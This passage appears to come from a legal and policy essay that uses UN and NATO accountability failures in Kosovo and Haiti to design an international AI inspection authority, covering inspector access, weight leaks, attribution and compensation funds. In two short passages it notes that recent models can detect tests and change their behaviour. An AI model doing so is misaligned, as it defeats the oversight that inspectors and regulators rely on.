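The NATO-led force detained far more people. In 2001 it usually held about a hundred at Camp Bondsteel, and at times nearly two hundred. In July 1999 UNMIK's *Statement on the right of KFOR to apprehend and detain* had described detention as a power to arrest people suspected of crimes such as murder, arson and kidnapping until UNMIK could take over law enforcement. By September 2001 the commander's test was whether a person "represents a threat to the safe and secure environment". That test covered people not suspected of any crime, and the force used it widely during the fighting in neighbouring southern Serbia and Macedonia.

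Each case passed through the force's staff, the regional commanders and a review panel at headquarters before the commander decided. None of these reviewers was independent of him. Most detainees told OSCE monitors that they had received nothing in writing about the legal basis for their detention. They could hire a lawyer at their own expense, but nobody told them this.

In October 2001 the commander put the practice into a written order, Detention Directive 42. According to Amnesty International, regional commanders could hold someone for 72 hours. The force's commander could hold someone for 30 days and then extend the period, and nobody else could release them. Detainees could petition only the commander who had detained them. The directive described the power as "a military decision, not a judicial one".

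The force did reduce its use of this power. Abraham (2003), in the *American University Law Review*, cites OSCE figures showing a fall from about 100 detainees in September 2001 to one in February 2002, although the regional commanders still held about ten people a month under their power to detain for shorter periods. NATO kept the directive. Its secretary general, George Robertson, told Amnesty International in November 2003 that the detentions were lawful and the balance acceptable.

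### The security argument

UNMIK's justice department based executive detention on Resolution 1244, which it read as permitting any measure necessary for public safety and the proper administration of justice. The practical case for detention was stronger than the legal one. Armed groups were killing Serbs, and local judges released Albanian suspects despite strong evidence, out of bias or fear. Abraham points out that the human rights groups that condemned the detentions had also been demanding that the UN act against ethnic violence. UNMIK and the force also had intelligence they could not reveal in open court without exposing informants.

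An internal UNMIK paper from early 2001 went further, arguing that the mission had to choose between human rights and security. The OSCE disagreed and proposed that international judges and prosecutors handle the sensitive evidence inside the ordinary courts. The force was willing to hand over cases if an international prosecutor took them, but the region around Camp Bondsteel had only one, who was overloaded. Appointing a second would have been a modest expense for a mission of that size.

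Emergencies can justify a short delay before a detainee sees a judge. The European Court of Human Rights accepted seven days in Northern Ireland, where detainees could still challenge their arrest in court, but found 14 days too long in south-eastern Turkey. The bus suspects waited almost six months between Haekkerup's first order and the Commission's hearing. Nobody can tell whether the detentions prevented further attacks. They produced no convictions in either of the two cases. By March 2001 the Secretary-General was telling the Security Council that the emergency phase was largely over.

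### From cells to data centres

No current proposal would let an AI authority detain anyone. Its coercive powers would apply to buildings, records and machines. Inspectors would enter a data centre, copy logs and internal documents, test a model, and sometimes order the company to stop training it or withdraw it from use. If a company refused entry, the host state's police would have to get the inspectors in.

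A shutdown order is the closest match to executive detention. It takes effect before anyone has proved a violation, and its harm grows each day. After a serious accident, the head of the authority, who signs the order, would take the blame for lifting it too early but would hardly suffer for keeping it a month too long. Haekkerup was in a similar position after eleven people died on a bus.

Entering premises and copying files are less drastic than detention, but a later ruling cannot fully undo them. A court could free Behluli, Gashi and Veliu, while a company that wins its case cannot be sure that no copies of its files remain. So the rules on what inspectors may see and take away matter at least as much as the right to appeal. International inspectors have worked under such rules for half a century.

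### How nuclear inspections work

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under its early-1970s model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Director General proposes each inspector to the state by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later, as Iran did in September 2023 for about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. The Director General's only remedy under the agreement is to refer such obstruction to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states.

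The state declares its nuclear material and the inspectors check the declaration. They compare the records with the material on site, take samples, and install seals and cameras. For routine visits they normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours where a plant holds plutonium or uranium enriched above five per cent, and some visits are unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. The inspectors may not operate the plant themselves or order its staff to do so.

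The agency must take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can keep the documents on its own premises, where inspectors read them. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement from 1997, gave inspectors access to more places. In return, it requires a strict system for protecting confidential information, with procedures for breaches, and lets states limit what inspectors see to protect trade secrets.

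Under the model agreement, if an inspection causes damage, other than damage from a nuclear accident, the state and the agency settle the claim under international law. A company that owns the plant has no claim of its own under the agreement and depends on its government to pursue one.

### How chemical weapons inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, affects private business more directly, because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary chemical plants. A state has 30 days to object to an inspector, and silence counts as acceptance. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state may no longer remove anyone from that team, so it cannot wait to see who is coming and then reject the best expert.

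A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if the request is frivolous or abusive. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the procedure remains untested.

During a challenge inspection, the host may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

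A Confidentiality Annex sets rules for handling what inspectors learn. The organisation may request only the information it needs, and staff may see it only if their work requires it. Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. If there are sufficient signs of a breach, the Director-General must promptly investigate and discipline those responsible, and may waive their immunity in serious cases.

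Under the Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for a breach of confidentiality by its staff. Governments had a reason to agree to this, since their contributions would otherwise pay for the harm caused by a dishonest inspector. If a breach involves both a state and the organisation, a commission appointed by the member states considers the dispute, but companies cannot take a case to it.

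The best-known investigation under these rules concerned the disclosure of a disagreement among staff, not of trade secrets. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment became public, and it cast doubt on the OPCW's findings about an alleged chlorine attack in Douma, Syria. Investigators concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors, whom their supporters regard as whistleblowers, had breached confidentiality. An AI treaty that copied the Annex would also have to decide when an inspector may reveal a disagreement over a test result.

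### Where these rules fit AI badly

Nuclear material is easier to count than model weights. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and a theft leaves a shortfall in the records that inspectors can find. Copying weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive, and nobody can recall the file once it is on the internet.

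A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Gomes uses such results to argue against relying on restrictions, since the same attack worked on a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt. For inspections, the results support applying the strictest rules only to the few models whose weights would add a new danger if they leaked. Millions of models are already public, and inspectors can handle those without much secrecy.

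Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have to infer what an AI model can do from its answers. The result depends on the questions, the tools the model may use and how hard the testers try. Rost adds that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. An inspection that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than a plutonium count that matches the facility's records.

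The rules on managed access also need rewriting. A chemical plant can log off its computers because the inspectors are looking for chemicals, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers. The treaty should instead let the company hide customers' data and unrelated projects while the inspectors examine the model and its training records.

A five-year secrecy agreement may be long enough for model weights, which lose most of their commercial value as newer models appear. But it is too short for a test result that explains how to make a weapon, because the instructions will still work after the agreement expires.

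### An invented leak

In this invented case, four inspectors, one of them on loan from a government institute, spend six days at a developer's data centre testing an unreleased model that cost two billion dollars to develop. Seven weeks later the weights appear on a file-sharing site. The developer finds that someone used the loaned inspector's login to copy a large file on the fifth day. The inspector, who has gone home, denies copying it and suggests that a hacker or one of the developer's own staff stole the password.

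| | Under the nuclear rules | Under the chemical weapons rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates? | The agency itself | The organisation's Director-General |
| Who has a right to be told? | At most the state, not the developer | At most the state, not the developer |
| Who can go on trial? | The inspector, if the copying was not an official act or the agency waives immunity | The inspector, on the same conditions |
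| Who pays? | Perhaps the agency, if the developer's government brings a claim | Not the organisation |

Under both sets of rules, the organisation whose inspector is suspected would run the inquiry. It would hold the inspector's laptop and travel records, and it would have an interest in blaming a hacker. Police in the host state could investigate the data centre, but they would need the organisation's cooperation for anything in its offices.

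An inspector who steals files should not keep immunity for long, but copying some files is part of the job, so someone would first have to rule that this copy was not an official act. Even a convicted inspector could not pay the developer two billion dollars, so the treaty's compensation rules would have to name another payer.

Secrecy could also delay the public warning. If the leaked model helps people build weapons or break into computer systems, hospitals and governments everywhere need to know within hours. Neither set of rules was written for a leak that endangers third parties, so an AI treaty should require an immediate warning to all member states, before anyone determines who was at fault.

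The developer's account deserves suspicion too. Its own security may have been poor, and it would have a motive to blame an inspector if customers or investors were about to sue. Without records that both sides trust, even an honest inquiry might not establish who was responsible.

### Safeguards for AI inspections

Inspectors should need a judge's approval before they enter without notice, search offices or copy documents against a company's will. Routine tests that a licence requires would not need approval. A duty judge from the authority's tribunal could decide within hours and without warning the company, as judges do with search warrants. The request would name the site, the suspected breach, the records sought and the date the permission ends. If waiting would let someone destroy evidence, the inspectors could secure the machines first and go to the judge within 24 hours. Shutdown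 orders would follow the emergency procedure for licences.

The European Union's competition inspectors work under a milder version of this rule. They may search a company on the European Commission's own decision, but they need a national judge's approval to search a private home. The judge checks whether the search is arbitrary or excessive, and the EU's courts decide whether it is necessary. The same division would suit an AI authority where national law also requires a local judge's approval, because it would keep dozens of national courts from ruling separately on the same safety concern.

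If the judge refuses, the authority should be able to appeal or return with new evidence, but not to take the same request to a body of its own choosing, as UNMIK did in 2001. The judges should sit for fixed terms that do not depend on the authority's head. When they arrive, inspectors should give the company the order itself, with the reasons for it and how to challenge it. Even if some reasons are secret, the company should always learn their substance, as with licences.

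The invented leak would have been easier to resolve if the authority and the company had each held an identical log of every door opened, device connected, command run and file copied. Neither side should be able to alter the logs, and the complaints office should be able to read both without asking permission. The company could learn from detailed logs how inspectors work, which could help it prepare for the next visit. Inspectors could therefore seal the part that reveals their methods, so that only the complaints office and the tribunal would be able to open it.

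Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover governments as well as companies. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and many of those inspectors were on loan from governments. An AI inspector on loan should work under the authority's orders alone, and no team should consist mainly of people from a country with a competing developer. Inspectors should hold no shares in AI companies. For perhaps two years, they should not inspect a former employer or take a job with a company they have inspected.

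Stricter rules could leave the authority without staff, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies. A former employee of one developer could still inspect another if a colleague with no industry ties had to be present for every test. The state or company could object to an inspector for a stated reason, and the tribunal would decide. This right would be narrower than the one Iran used, which requires no reason. As under the chemical weapons rules, the state or company should not be able to object after the authority has announced the visit.

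The best protection against a leak is to leave the weights where they are. The IAEA lets the most sensitive plant designs stay on site, and inspectors could likewise bring their tests to the developer's premises. The company's staff would run the model on machines without an internet connection, and the inspectors would leave with only scores and short notes. Exporting any larger file would require one key from the company and another from the authority, so the stolen password in the invented case would not have been enough on its own.

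This arrangement lets the company cheat in two ways. It could present a tamer version of the model, so the inspectors should calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights and later compare it with that of the version in use. It could also record the secret test questions, so the inspectors should use each sensitive question only once or run it on a sealed machine that they bring and then wipe in the company's presence. Neither precaution helps if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, so the inspectors would also need records of how it behaves in ordinary use, with customers' personal details removed.

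## Deciding who is responsible and paying for harm

In the hypothetical leak, the developer has lost a model that cost two billion dollars, and the main suspect is an inspector on loan from a government institute. Before anyone pays, a court or claims body has to decide whether the copying was an act of the authority, the inspector's government or the inspector alone. Lawyers call this attribution. In Kosovo, where several organisations shared the work of governing, attribution determined whether victims could sue anyone.

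### Who answered for a cluster bomb

UNMIK had branches run by the UN, the OSCE and the EU and, until June 2000, a fourth run by the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR. All four acted as UNMIK's agents, so UNMIK was legally responsible for their acts, according to *Toxic Injustice* (2022), a study by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Opre Roma Kosovo, which advocate for former residents of the mission's camps. The NATO-led force was separate, and its soldiers remained members of their national armies.

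In March 2000, boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica found cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother. French troops led the international security force in that area, and UN police wrote that the force had known about the bombs for months without treating them as a priority. The boys' father took France to the European Court of Human Rights. Ruzhdi Saramati also complained to the court. The force's commander had detained him for about six months after Kosovo's Supreme Court ordered his release. He brought his case against France and Norway because French and Norwegian officers had held the command.

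The Court decided both cases together in May 2007, in *Behrami and Saramati*. It found that clearing the bombs was UNMIK's task, so the UN was responsible for the failure to do it. It also attributed the detention to the UN. Although NATO gave the orders, the Court found that the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force because the Council had authorised it, defined its mandate and received reports on it. The UN has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court declared the complaints inadmissible. Five months later it used the same reasoning to reject complaints from Bosnian officials whom the High Representative had dismissed.

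The Court feared that states would stop sending troops to UN-authorised missions if they had to defend every operation before it. That concern is serious, but the Court's test ignores who could have prevented the harm. Nobody at UN headquarters could have fenced off the bombs or unlocked Saramati's cell. The international lawyers Marko Milanović and Tatjana Papić objected in 2009 that the Court had confused whether the Council may lawfully hand its powers to a military force with whether the soldiers' acts then count as the UN's or their own states'. The UN did not accept the result either. In June 2008 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that the UN's responsibility extended only as far as its effective operational control.

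### The rule of effective control

The International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts legal rules for the UN General Assembly, took the same view in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under Article 7, when a state places personnel at an organisation's disposal, their conduct counts as the organisation's act if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". In its commentary, the Commission criticises *Behrami and Saramati* because ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act. The articles are not a treaty, but courts cite them.

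In July 2011 the European Court moved towards this rule in *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom*. British troops had held Hilal al-Jedda, who had Iraqi and British nationality, in Basra for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that the UN was responsible for the detention because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force in Iraq. The Court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over that force, and awarded al-Jedda 25,000 euros. It left its earlier decision in place and distinguished Iraq from Kosovo, partly because American and British troops had been in Iraq under their own command before the Council authorised the force. Because Britain's argument failed both tests, the Court avoided choosing between them.

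In 2013, in a case about the Srebrenica massacre, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that the same act can be attributed to both a state and the UN. The Dutch government had taken part in decisions about the evacuation, so it was liable for the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. In 2019 the same court held the state liable to the relatives of about 350 other men, but only for ten per cent of their losses, because it estimated that the men would have had a ten per cent chance of surviving if they had stayed in the compound. The UN was immune from suit, so these relatives could win compensation in court only from the state.

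### Inspectors on loan

An AI authority will probably borrow many inspectors from national AI institutes. If a borrowed inspector causes harm, responsibility under the Commission's articles depends on facts that outsiders can rarely see.

| What happened | Whose act it probably is |
|---|---|
| The authority's team leader told the inspector to copy the file for a test, and a thief then took the copy | The authority's |
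| The inspector's own government secretly ordered the copying | That government's |
| The inspector copied the file to sell it | Disputed |
| The team leader ordered the copy, and the institute's badly secured laptop let the thief in | Perhaps both |

The disputed case depends on Article 8, which makes an organisation responsible for agents who break its rules if they act in an official capacity and within the organisation's functions. An inspector who steals using an official login during an official visit might meet that condition. The authority would reply that theft is a private act. If that argument succeeded, the developer might have a claim only against the inspector, who cannot pay.

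Responsibility also depends on the inspector's loan contract. The Commission has a special rule for troops on UN missions because they remain subject to their own army's discipline. If an institute releases an inspector completely, and only the authority can give orders, discipline or dismiss, the inspector becomes the authority's agent in the ordinary way. The conflict-of-interest rule that borrowed inspectors work under the authority's orders alone would therefore also simplify attribution.

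Even so, a developer or a hospital should not have to work out who gave an order inside an organisation whose files it cannot read. The draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights addresses a similar problem by letting the EU and a member state become joint defendants, so judges can hold them jointly responsible without dividing the blame. An AI treaty could go further and make the authority pay first in every case involving its inspections. The authority could then recover the money from the lending state if that state had ordered the act or had knowingly sent an unsuitable person. If the treaty let it recover money in other cases, governments might stop lending their experts, as the European Court feared they would stop lending troops.

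### The camps at Mitrovica

Finding an institution responsible for harm does not guarantee that the victims are paid. In the best-documented case from Kosovo, UNMIK's own review body found UNMIK responsible, but the victims received nothing.

In June 1999 ethnic Albanians attacked the Roma Mahala, a neighbourhood of about 8,000 people in southern Mitrovica, because they regarded the Roma as allies of the Serbs. Most residents fled abroad. Between September 1999 and January 2000 UNHCR opened two camps in the north of the city, Česmin Lug and Žitkovac, for some of the others, and more families moved into abandoned army barracks. About 600 people from three related minorities, the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians, ended up in the camps. UNHCR planned to keep them there for 45 to 90 days. UNMIK took over the camps in 2001, and the last one closed in 2013.

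Three of the camps were near the waste heaps of Trepča, one of the largest lead smelters in Europe. Scientists had been documenting its pollution since the 1970s, and a Special Representative later acknowledged that people knew about it before the camps opened. Children absorb lead more easily than adults, and it can permanently damage their brains. Many families lived in shacks, some with dirt floors, and without running water they could not easily wash off the lead dust.

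| Date | What UNMIK knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | The smelter was endangering children and pregnant women | Closed the smelter but kept the camps |
| Next few years | Its own study found lead at 122 times the acceptable level in soil and 176 times in vegetation, and advised moving the residents | Apparently nothing for about three years |
| July and October 2004 | The World Health Organization (WHO) found dangerous blood levels in most of the camps' children and urged immediate evacuation | Formed a task force in 2005 |
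| Early 2006 | The permanent homes were not ready | Moved most residents to Osterode, a former military camp 150 metres from Česmin Lug |
| 2007 | The residents were still living beside the waste heaps | Ended blood tests and treatment |

Kouchner, a doctor, said in August 2000 that he "would be derelict" to let the smelter threaten people's health for another day. He was right to close it, but the closure did not remove the lead already in the soil. According to Euronews (2019), a UN expert who visited Kosovo found that the UN had begun taking measures to protect its own peacekeepers in 2000.

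Osterode had running water and paved ground, and WHO judged it safer than Česmin Lug. Most of the people in Česmin Lug refused to move there because they thought it was just as contaminated. American health officials reported in 2011 that Osterode's soil still had unacceptable levels of lead. WHO had started treating people with substances that bind to lead and help clear it from the blood, relying on UNMIK's promise to move everyone within six months. The treatment may make the body absorb more lead if exposure continues, so WHO stopped it when UNMIK did not keep its promise.

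### Ten years of claims

In 2006 the American lawyer Dianne Post filed compensation claims with the UN's Office of Legal Affairs for a group of residents. A British law firm added more than 800 people to the claims in 2009. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to hear a complaint for 184 victims, because UNMIK was not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

For five years the UN's lawyers replied that the matter was complex and still under review. When Post's clients turned to the Human Rights Advisory Panel in 2008, UNMIK argued that they had to wait for the lawyers in New York. UNMIK's new rules of October 2009 then forced the Panel to drop the case by excluding any complaint that might become a UN compensation claim. In July 2011 the Office of Legal Affairs rejected the claims in a two-page letter. It reasoned that they asked for a review of how UNMIK had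 carried out its mandate, so they lacked the private-law character that the UN's duty to settle claims requires. UNMIK had taken the case from the Panel on the ground that it might be a private-law claim, which the UN's lawyers then decided it was not.

The UN usually excludes complaints about policy, and these claims did involve policy because deciding where to house displaced people is a task of government. But a landlord who houses families on poisoned ground commits a civil wrong, and people usually regard claims for illness and death as private-law claims.

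The Panel reopened the case in 2012, and UNMIK did not respond on the substance until December 2014. In its opinion of 26 February 2016, the Panel found that UNMIK had violated the 138 complainants' right to life, their right to health and the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment (Human Rights Advisory Panel, 2016). It also found discrimination, because only people from these minorities had to live on the contaminated land and UNMIK was much slower to rebuild their neighbourhood than the homes of other displaced people. *From Discrimination to Accountability* (Berisha and Lindstrom, 2024) cites a comparison from the complaint, that UNMIK had moved about 1,000 Albanians out of the village of Hade and compensated them during an unrelated environmental emergency.

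UNMIK offered two main defences. It blamed the residents' "unhealthy" way of life, including melting down scrap metal. Home smelting does release lead, but WHO had identified the Trepča complex as the main source. UNMIK also argued that it could not find another site acceptable to local leaders, which was probably true given the hostility towards Roma on both sides of the city. The Panel answered that such attitudes should not take priority over the life and health of vulnerable people (Rorke 2016, *UNMIK and lead-poisoned Roma IDP camps*).

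### Regret and ten thousand dollars

The Panel recommended a public apology and adequate compensation for material and moral damage. In April 2016 the Special Representative, Zahir Tanin, expressed "regret regarding the adverse health conditions", according to an UNMIK press release (2016), and referred the question of compensation to UN headquarters. His formal decision also wrongly stated that the UN had already assessed compensation through its claims process, when the lawyers had refused to consider the claims.

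Officials in New York drafted a sincere apology. According to press reports cited in *Toxic Injustice*, the Office of Legal Affairs kept asking for changes to any wording that could count as an admission of responsibility. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon left office in December 2016 without publishing it. In May 2017 his successor, António Guterres, expressed regret for the suffering without accepting responsibility, and announced a voluntary trust fund.

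The fund was for community projects in health, economic development and infrastructure, which UN Peacekeeping said would benefit the three minorities more broadly. Former camp residents would have had no individual claim on it. Human Rights Watch (2017) objected that human rights law requires individual compensation and that general services would not offset the harm. Community projects such as clinics can help people who lack documents or whom the lawyers never found. But the projects the UN carried out included campaigns on dental hygiene and breast cancer, which do not help a teenager with seizures from lead.

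The fund received one contribution of 10,000 dollars, which would be less than 17 dollars for each of the 600 or so residents. One father told interviewers in 2022 that a visit to a doctor cost about 300 dollars. Associated Press (2019) reported that the fund had never started work for lack of money, and Berisha and Lindstrom still counted only the one contribution in 2024. In 2025 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a German human rights group, again described the fund as ineffective and noted that the UN had not responded to calls for an apology or compensation.

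The UN could have afforded much more. Paying 600 residents 50,000 dollars each, the maximum that the General Assembly allows for an injury, would have cost 30 million dollars, and the UN's peacekeeping budget for 2024–25 was about 5.6 billion. Its lawyers were probably more worried about precedent, since UN agencies house refugees in many unhealthy places. *Toxic Injustice* answers that an apology here would set a narrow precedent, because an independent panel had already established responsibility and the number of victims was small and fixed. I find this persuasive about the payment, but it would still set the precedent that a panel's findings lead to compensation.

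### Cholera in Haiti

The UN faced a far larger claim in Haiti. In October 2010, sewage from a base of Nepalese peacekeepers reached a tributary of Haiti's main river, and cholera broke out in a country with no recorded history of it. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and infected more than 800,000.

In November 2011 lawyers filed claims for 5,000 victims. Fifteen months later the UN's Office of Legal Affairs declared the claims "not receivable" because considering them would require reviewing political or policy matters. The Office did not cite any policy that explained the sewage. The victims then sued in New York, where a judge dismissed the case in January 2015 because of the UN's immunity. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. Meanwhile, Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, criticised the UN's refusal to accept responsibility as morally and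 legally indefensible.

On 1 December 2016 Ban told the General Assembly that the UN was "profoundly sorry" for its role, and that it had not done enough about the outbreak and its spread. He did not accept legal liability. He presented a two-year plan for 400 million dollars, half to fight cholera and improve water supplies and half to help the people and communities cholera had hurt most. Contributions were voluntary, and most governments did not contribute. In 2020 a group of UN human rights experts calculated that the UN had raised about five per cent of the sum and spent about three per cent.

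| | Lead poisoning, Kosovo | Cholera, Haiti |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | About 600 camp residents | More than 800,000 infected, about 10,000 dead |
| Independent finding against the UN | Yes, by the Panel in 2016 | No court or panel ruled on the merits |
| Response | Regret | Apology without legal liability |
| Sum raised | 10,000 dollars | About 20 million of 400 million dollars |
| Individual compensation | None | None as a general scheme |

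The Haitian victims got an apology and more money without a ruling in their favour, probably because the disaster was so large and so widely covered in the press. In both cases the UN relied on voluntary contributions, and governments had little reason to contribute when the UN denied that it was legally liable for the harm.

An AI treaty could address the fear that an apology creates legal liability by copying a simple rule from several Canadian provinces, where an apology does not count as an admission of fault in court. The authority's head could then apologise within days, and the tribunal could decide later what the authority owed.

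### How the UN handles claims

The missions' internal claims boards handle smaller cases, and the Office of Legal Affairs in New York handles the difficult ones. The office's lawyers defend the organisation and also decide whether it owes anything. They publish no instructions for claimants and usually do not publish their decisions, and claimants cannot appeal to an independent body.

In June 1998, General Assembly Resolution 52/247 limited what claimants can receive. For injury, illness or death, the UN pays at most 50,000 dollars per person, though the Secretary-General can ask the Assembly to exceed this limit in exceptional cases. The amount depends on local standards of compensation, so a family in a poor country may get much less. The payment covers economic losses such as medical costs, lost earnings and burial expenses. It does not cover pain or moral anguish, and this exclusion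 blocked most of the awards that the Panel in Kosovo recommended. For damaged belongings, the UN pays reasonable repair or replacement costs.

Claimants must file within six months of the injury or its discovery, and no later than a year after the mission's mandate ends. The Secretary-General may accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances. Six months may be enough after a road accident, but lead harms people slowly, and the parents in the camps did not always receive their children's blood test results.

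Like UNMIK's immunity regulation, the resolution also excludes damage from "operational necessity", such as soldiers knocking down a wall to reach wounded people. The Assembly's limits are understandable, since member states pay for peacekeeping, its costs were growing quickly in the 1990s, and a fixed maximum lets a mission plan its budget. The people drafting an AI authority's rules may find the resolution attractive for the same reasons.

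### A shutdown and its bill

In a hypothetical case, the authority orders a company to withdraw a widely used model because a test suggests that it can help people attack power grids. Three weeks later, the tribunal finds that the authority's staff mixed up two sets of results and ignored a laboratory's correction. By then, 2,000 small businesses that had built their services on the model have lost 80,000 dollars each, or 160 million dollars in total.

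If the treaty had copied Resolution 52/247 word for word, the businesses would probably receive nothing. Their losses are neither injuries nor damaged belongings, and the authority would describe a safety order as operational necessity. If the drafters had instead applied the 50,000-dollar limit to every kind of loss, the authority would pay at most 100 million dollars, and the businesses would bear the other 60 million.

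The limit covers even less of the total loss when losses are unequal. Suppose that 1,900 of the businesses lose 20,000 dollars each and 100 lose 1.22 million each, again 160 million in total. The 1,900 would recover everything, but the 100 would receive 50,000 dollars each, about four per cent of their losses. The authority would pay only 43 million altogether.

Capping the total compensation for an incident would be fairer than capping what each person receives. With 100 million dollars available, the authority could pay the first 20,000 dollars of every claim in full and divide the rest in proportion to the remaining losses. In the unequal case, the small businesses would again recover everything, and the large ones would receive 620,000 dollars each, about half their loss. The total payout would still have a known maximum, which governments and insurers want.

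Drafters also have to decide whether the authority pays for orders that were reasonable but turned out to be unnecessary. Its head might hesitate to stop a dangerous model if the authority always had to pay, but if it never paid, a few thousand users would bear the cost of protecting everyone else. One solution is for the authority to pay full compensation, up to the ceiling, when it was careless or exceeded its powers, as in this case. After a reasonable order, small businesses and public services could still receive a modest hardship payment, but the developer would get nothing because the risk of a justified halt is part of its business.

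### Where the money could come from

The UN's record is a strong argument against voluntary funds. An AI treaty could secure the money in four other ways.

| Source | Existing example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory contributions from members | UN peacekeeping budget | States have a legal duty to pay | Large payers are often late |
| Insurance | UN vehicle accidents | Quick payment of ordinary claims | Insurers limit or exclude huge losses |
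| Levy on licensed companies | Oil pollution fund | Money is available soon after the harm | Companies pay for the regulator's mistakes |
| State guarantee | Damage from space objects | Covers the authority if it runs out of money | Slow, and governments may dispute it |

Compulsory contributions make the members who control the authority pay for its errors, giving them a reason to supervise it. But the damages would be hard to cover. The OPCW's annual budget is roughly 80 million euros, less than the cost of the hypothetical shutdown. If the same budget paid for both inspections and damages, one bad order could stop inspections for a year, so compensation should come from a separate fund.

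Insurance works for burst pipes, car accidents and perhaps the loss of a company's documents. It works less well when the authority withdraws a popular model, because insurers depend on claims arriving at different times and a withdrawal hurts all the model's users on the same day. Insurers would therefore probably cover the authority only up to a fixed amount. But they would examine the authority's security before setting a price, which would give it a financial reason to protect model weights.

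**A levy on licensees** has a good precedent in the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year contribute in proportion to the amount they receive. When a tanker spills oil, the main fund pays fishermen, hotel owners and others whose losses exceed what the ship's owner must pay. Compensation for each spill has a ceiling, currently somewhat under 300 million dollars, and the fund reduces all payments proportionally when claims exceed it. Claimants can also sue the fund in the courts of the country where the damage occurred, which shows that an international organisation can survive such lawsuits.

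Oil companies pay for oil spills, but AI companies would be paying for the authority's mistakes, including some that harmed them. They could fairly complain, and the authority might become reluctant to refuse licences to the firms that finance its fund. Member states should therefore set the levy and split it with the companies. The companies' share could cover harm from models that the authority wrongly approved, since they profit from the approvals, and the states' share could cover wrongful orders and leaks.

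**A state guarantee** requires an organisation's member states to pay what it owes if it does not. Creditors of the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to keep tin prices stable, were not protected in this way when it ran out of money in 1985. The council owed large sums to banks and metal traders, and British judges held that its member states did not have to pay them. The states eventually settled for 182.5 million pounds, a fraction of the creditors' claims. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, by contrast, a state can claim compensation from an organisation's members if the organisation has not paid what is due within six months. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles contain no such guarantee, though they expect members to give an organisation the means to pay.

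No single source would be enough, so a treaty could combine them in layers. The authority would pay the first $10 million of any incident from its own budget, which would give its managers a direct reason to be careful. Insurers would pay the next $40 million, and the compensation fund up to $200 million more. In the hypothetical shutdown, the budget would pay $10 million, the insurers $40 million and the fund $110 million, and all 2,000 businesses would recover their full losses. Member states would guarantee the fund if it ran short of cash, but this would not raise the $250 million ceiling.

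The fund would not be hard to fill. If the authority licensed ten companies, each company owed $10 million a year, and member states together matched the companies' total, the fund would reach $200 million within a year. Contributions could then stop until a claim reduced it. American nuclear operators have a similar rule. Each reactor's owner must contribute after a serious accident at any reactor, so nobody has to set aside the full amount in advance.

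Under the ceiling, the developer in the hypothetical leak would recover only a small part of its two billion dollars. That is hard on a company that had to let the inspector in, and developers would reasonably ask for more protection before opening their laboratories. Member states could offer a separate guarantee for leaks that the tribunal traces to an inspector, with a limit agreed in advance because few governments would sign an unlimited promise. Users, patients and small businesses should still have first claim on the ordinary fund, because most of them cannot buy insurance or raise new capital as a frontier developer can.

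Payments also have to arrive in time. In Kosovo, ten years passed between the first claims and the Panel's opinion, and children in the camps had grown up by then. Once the complaints office found that a claim was probably justified, the fund could pay an advance, for example a quarter of the proven loss, within 30 days. If the tribunal later disagreed, the fund would seek repayment only from large companies and people who had lied.

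## Checking the authority from inside: auditors, investigators and whistleblowers

Compensation comes after the harm, but auditors, investigators and employees who report wrongdoing can sometimes catch a fault earlier because they see files that outsiders do not. UNMIK was subject to all of these checks, which helped to put one thief in prison and uncovered evidence of crime in eleven cases at Kosovo's public enterprises. However, the head of the mission decided what happened to most of the findings.

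### Who examined UNMIK's accounts

The Secretary-General reported on UNMIK to the Security Council, and the UN General Assembly approved the mission's budget and later compared it with actual spending. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which the Assembly created in 1994, audits UN bodies and investigates misconduct. Since 2005 the UN has also had an Ethics Office, which reviews officials' private interests and handles complaints of retaliation.

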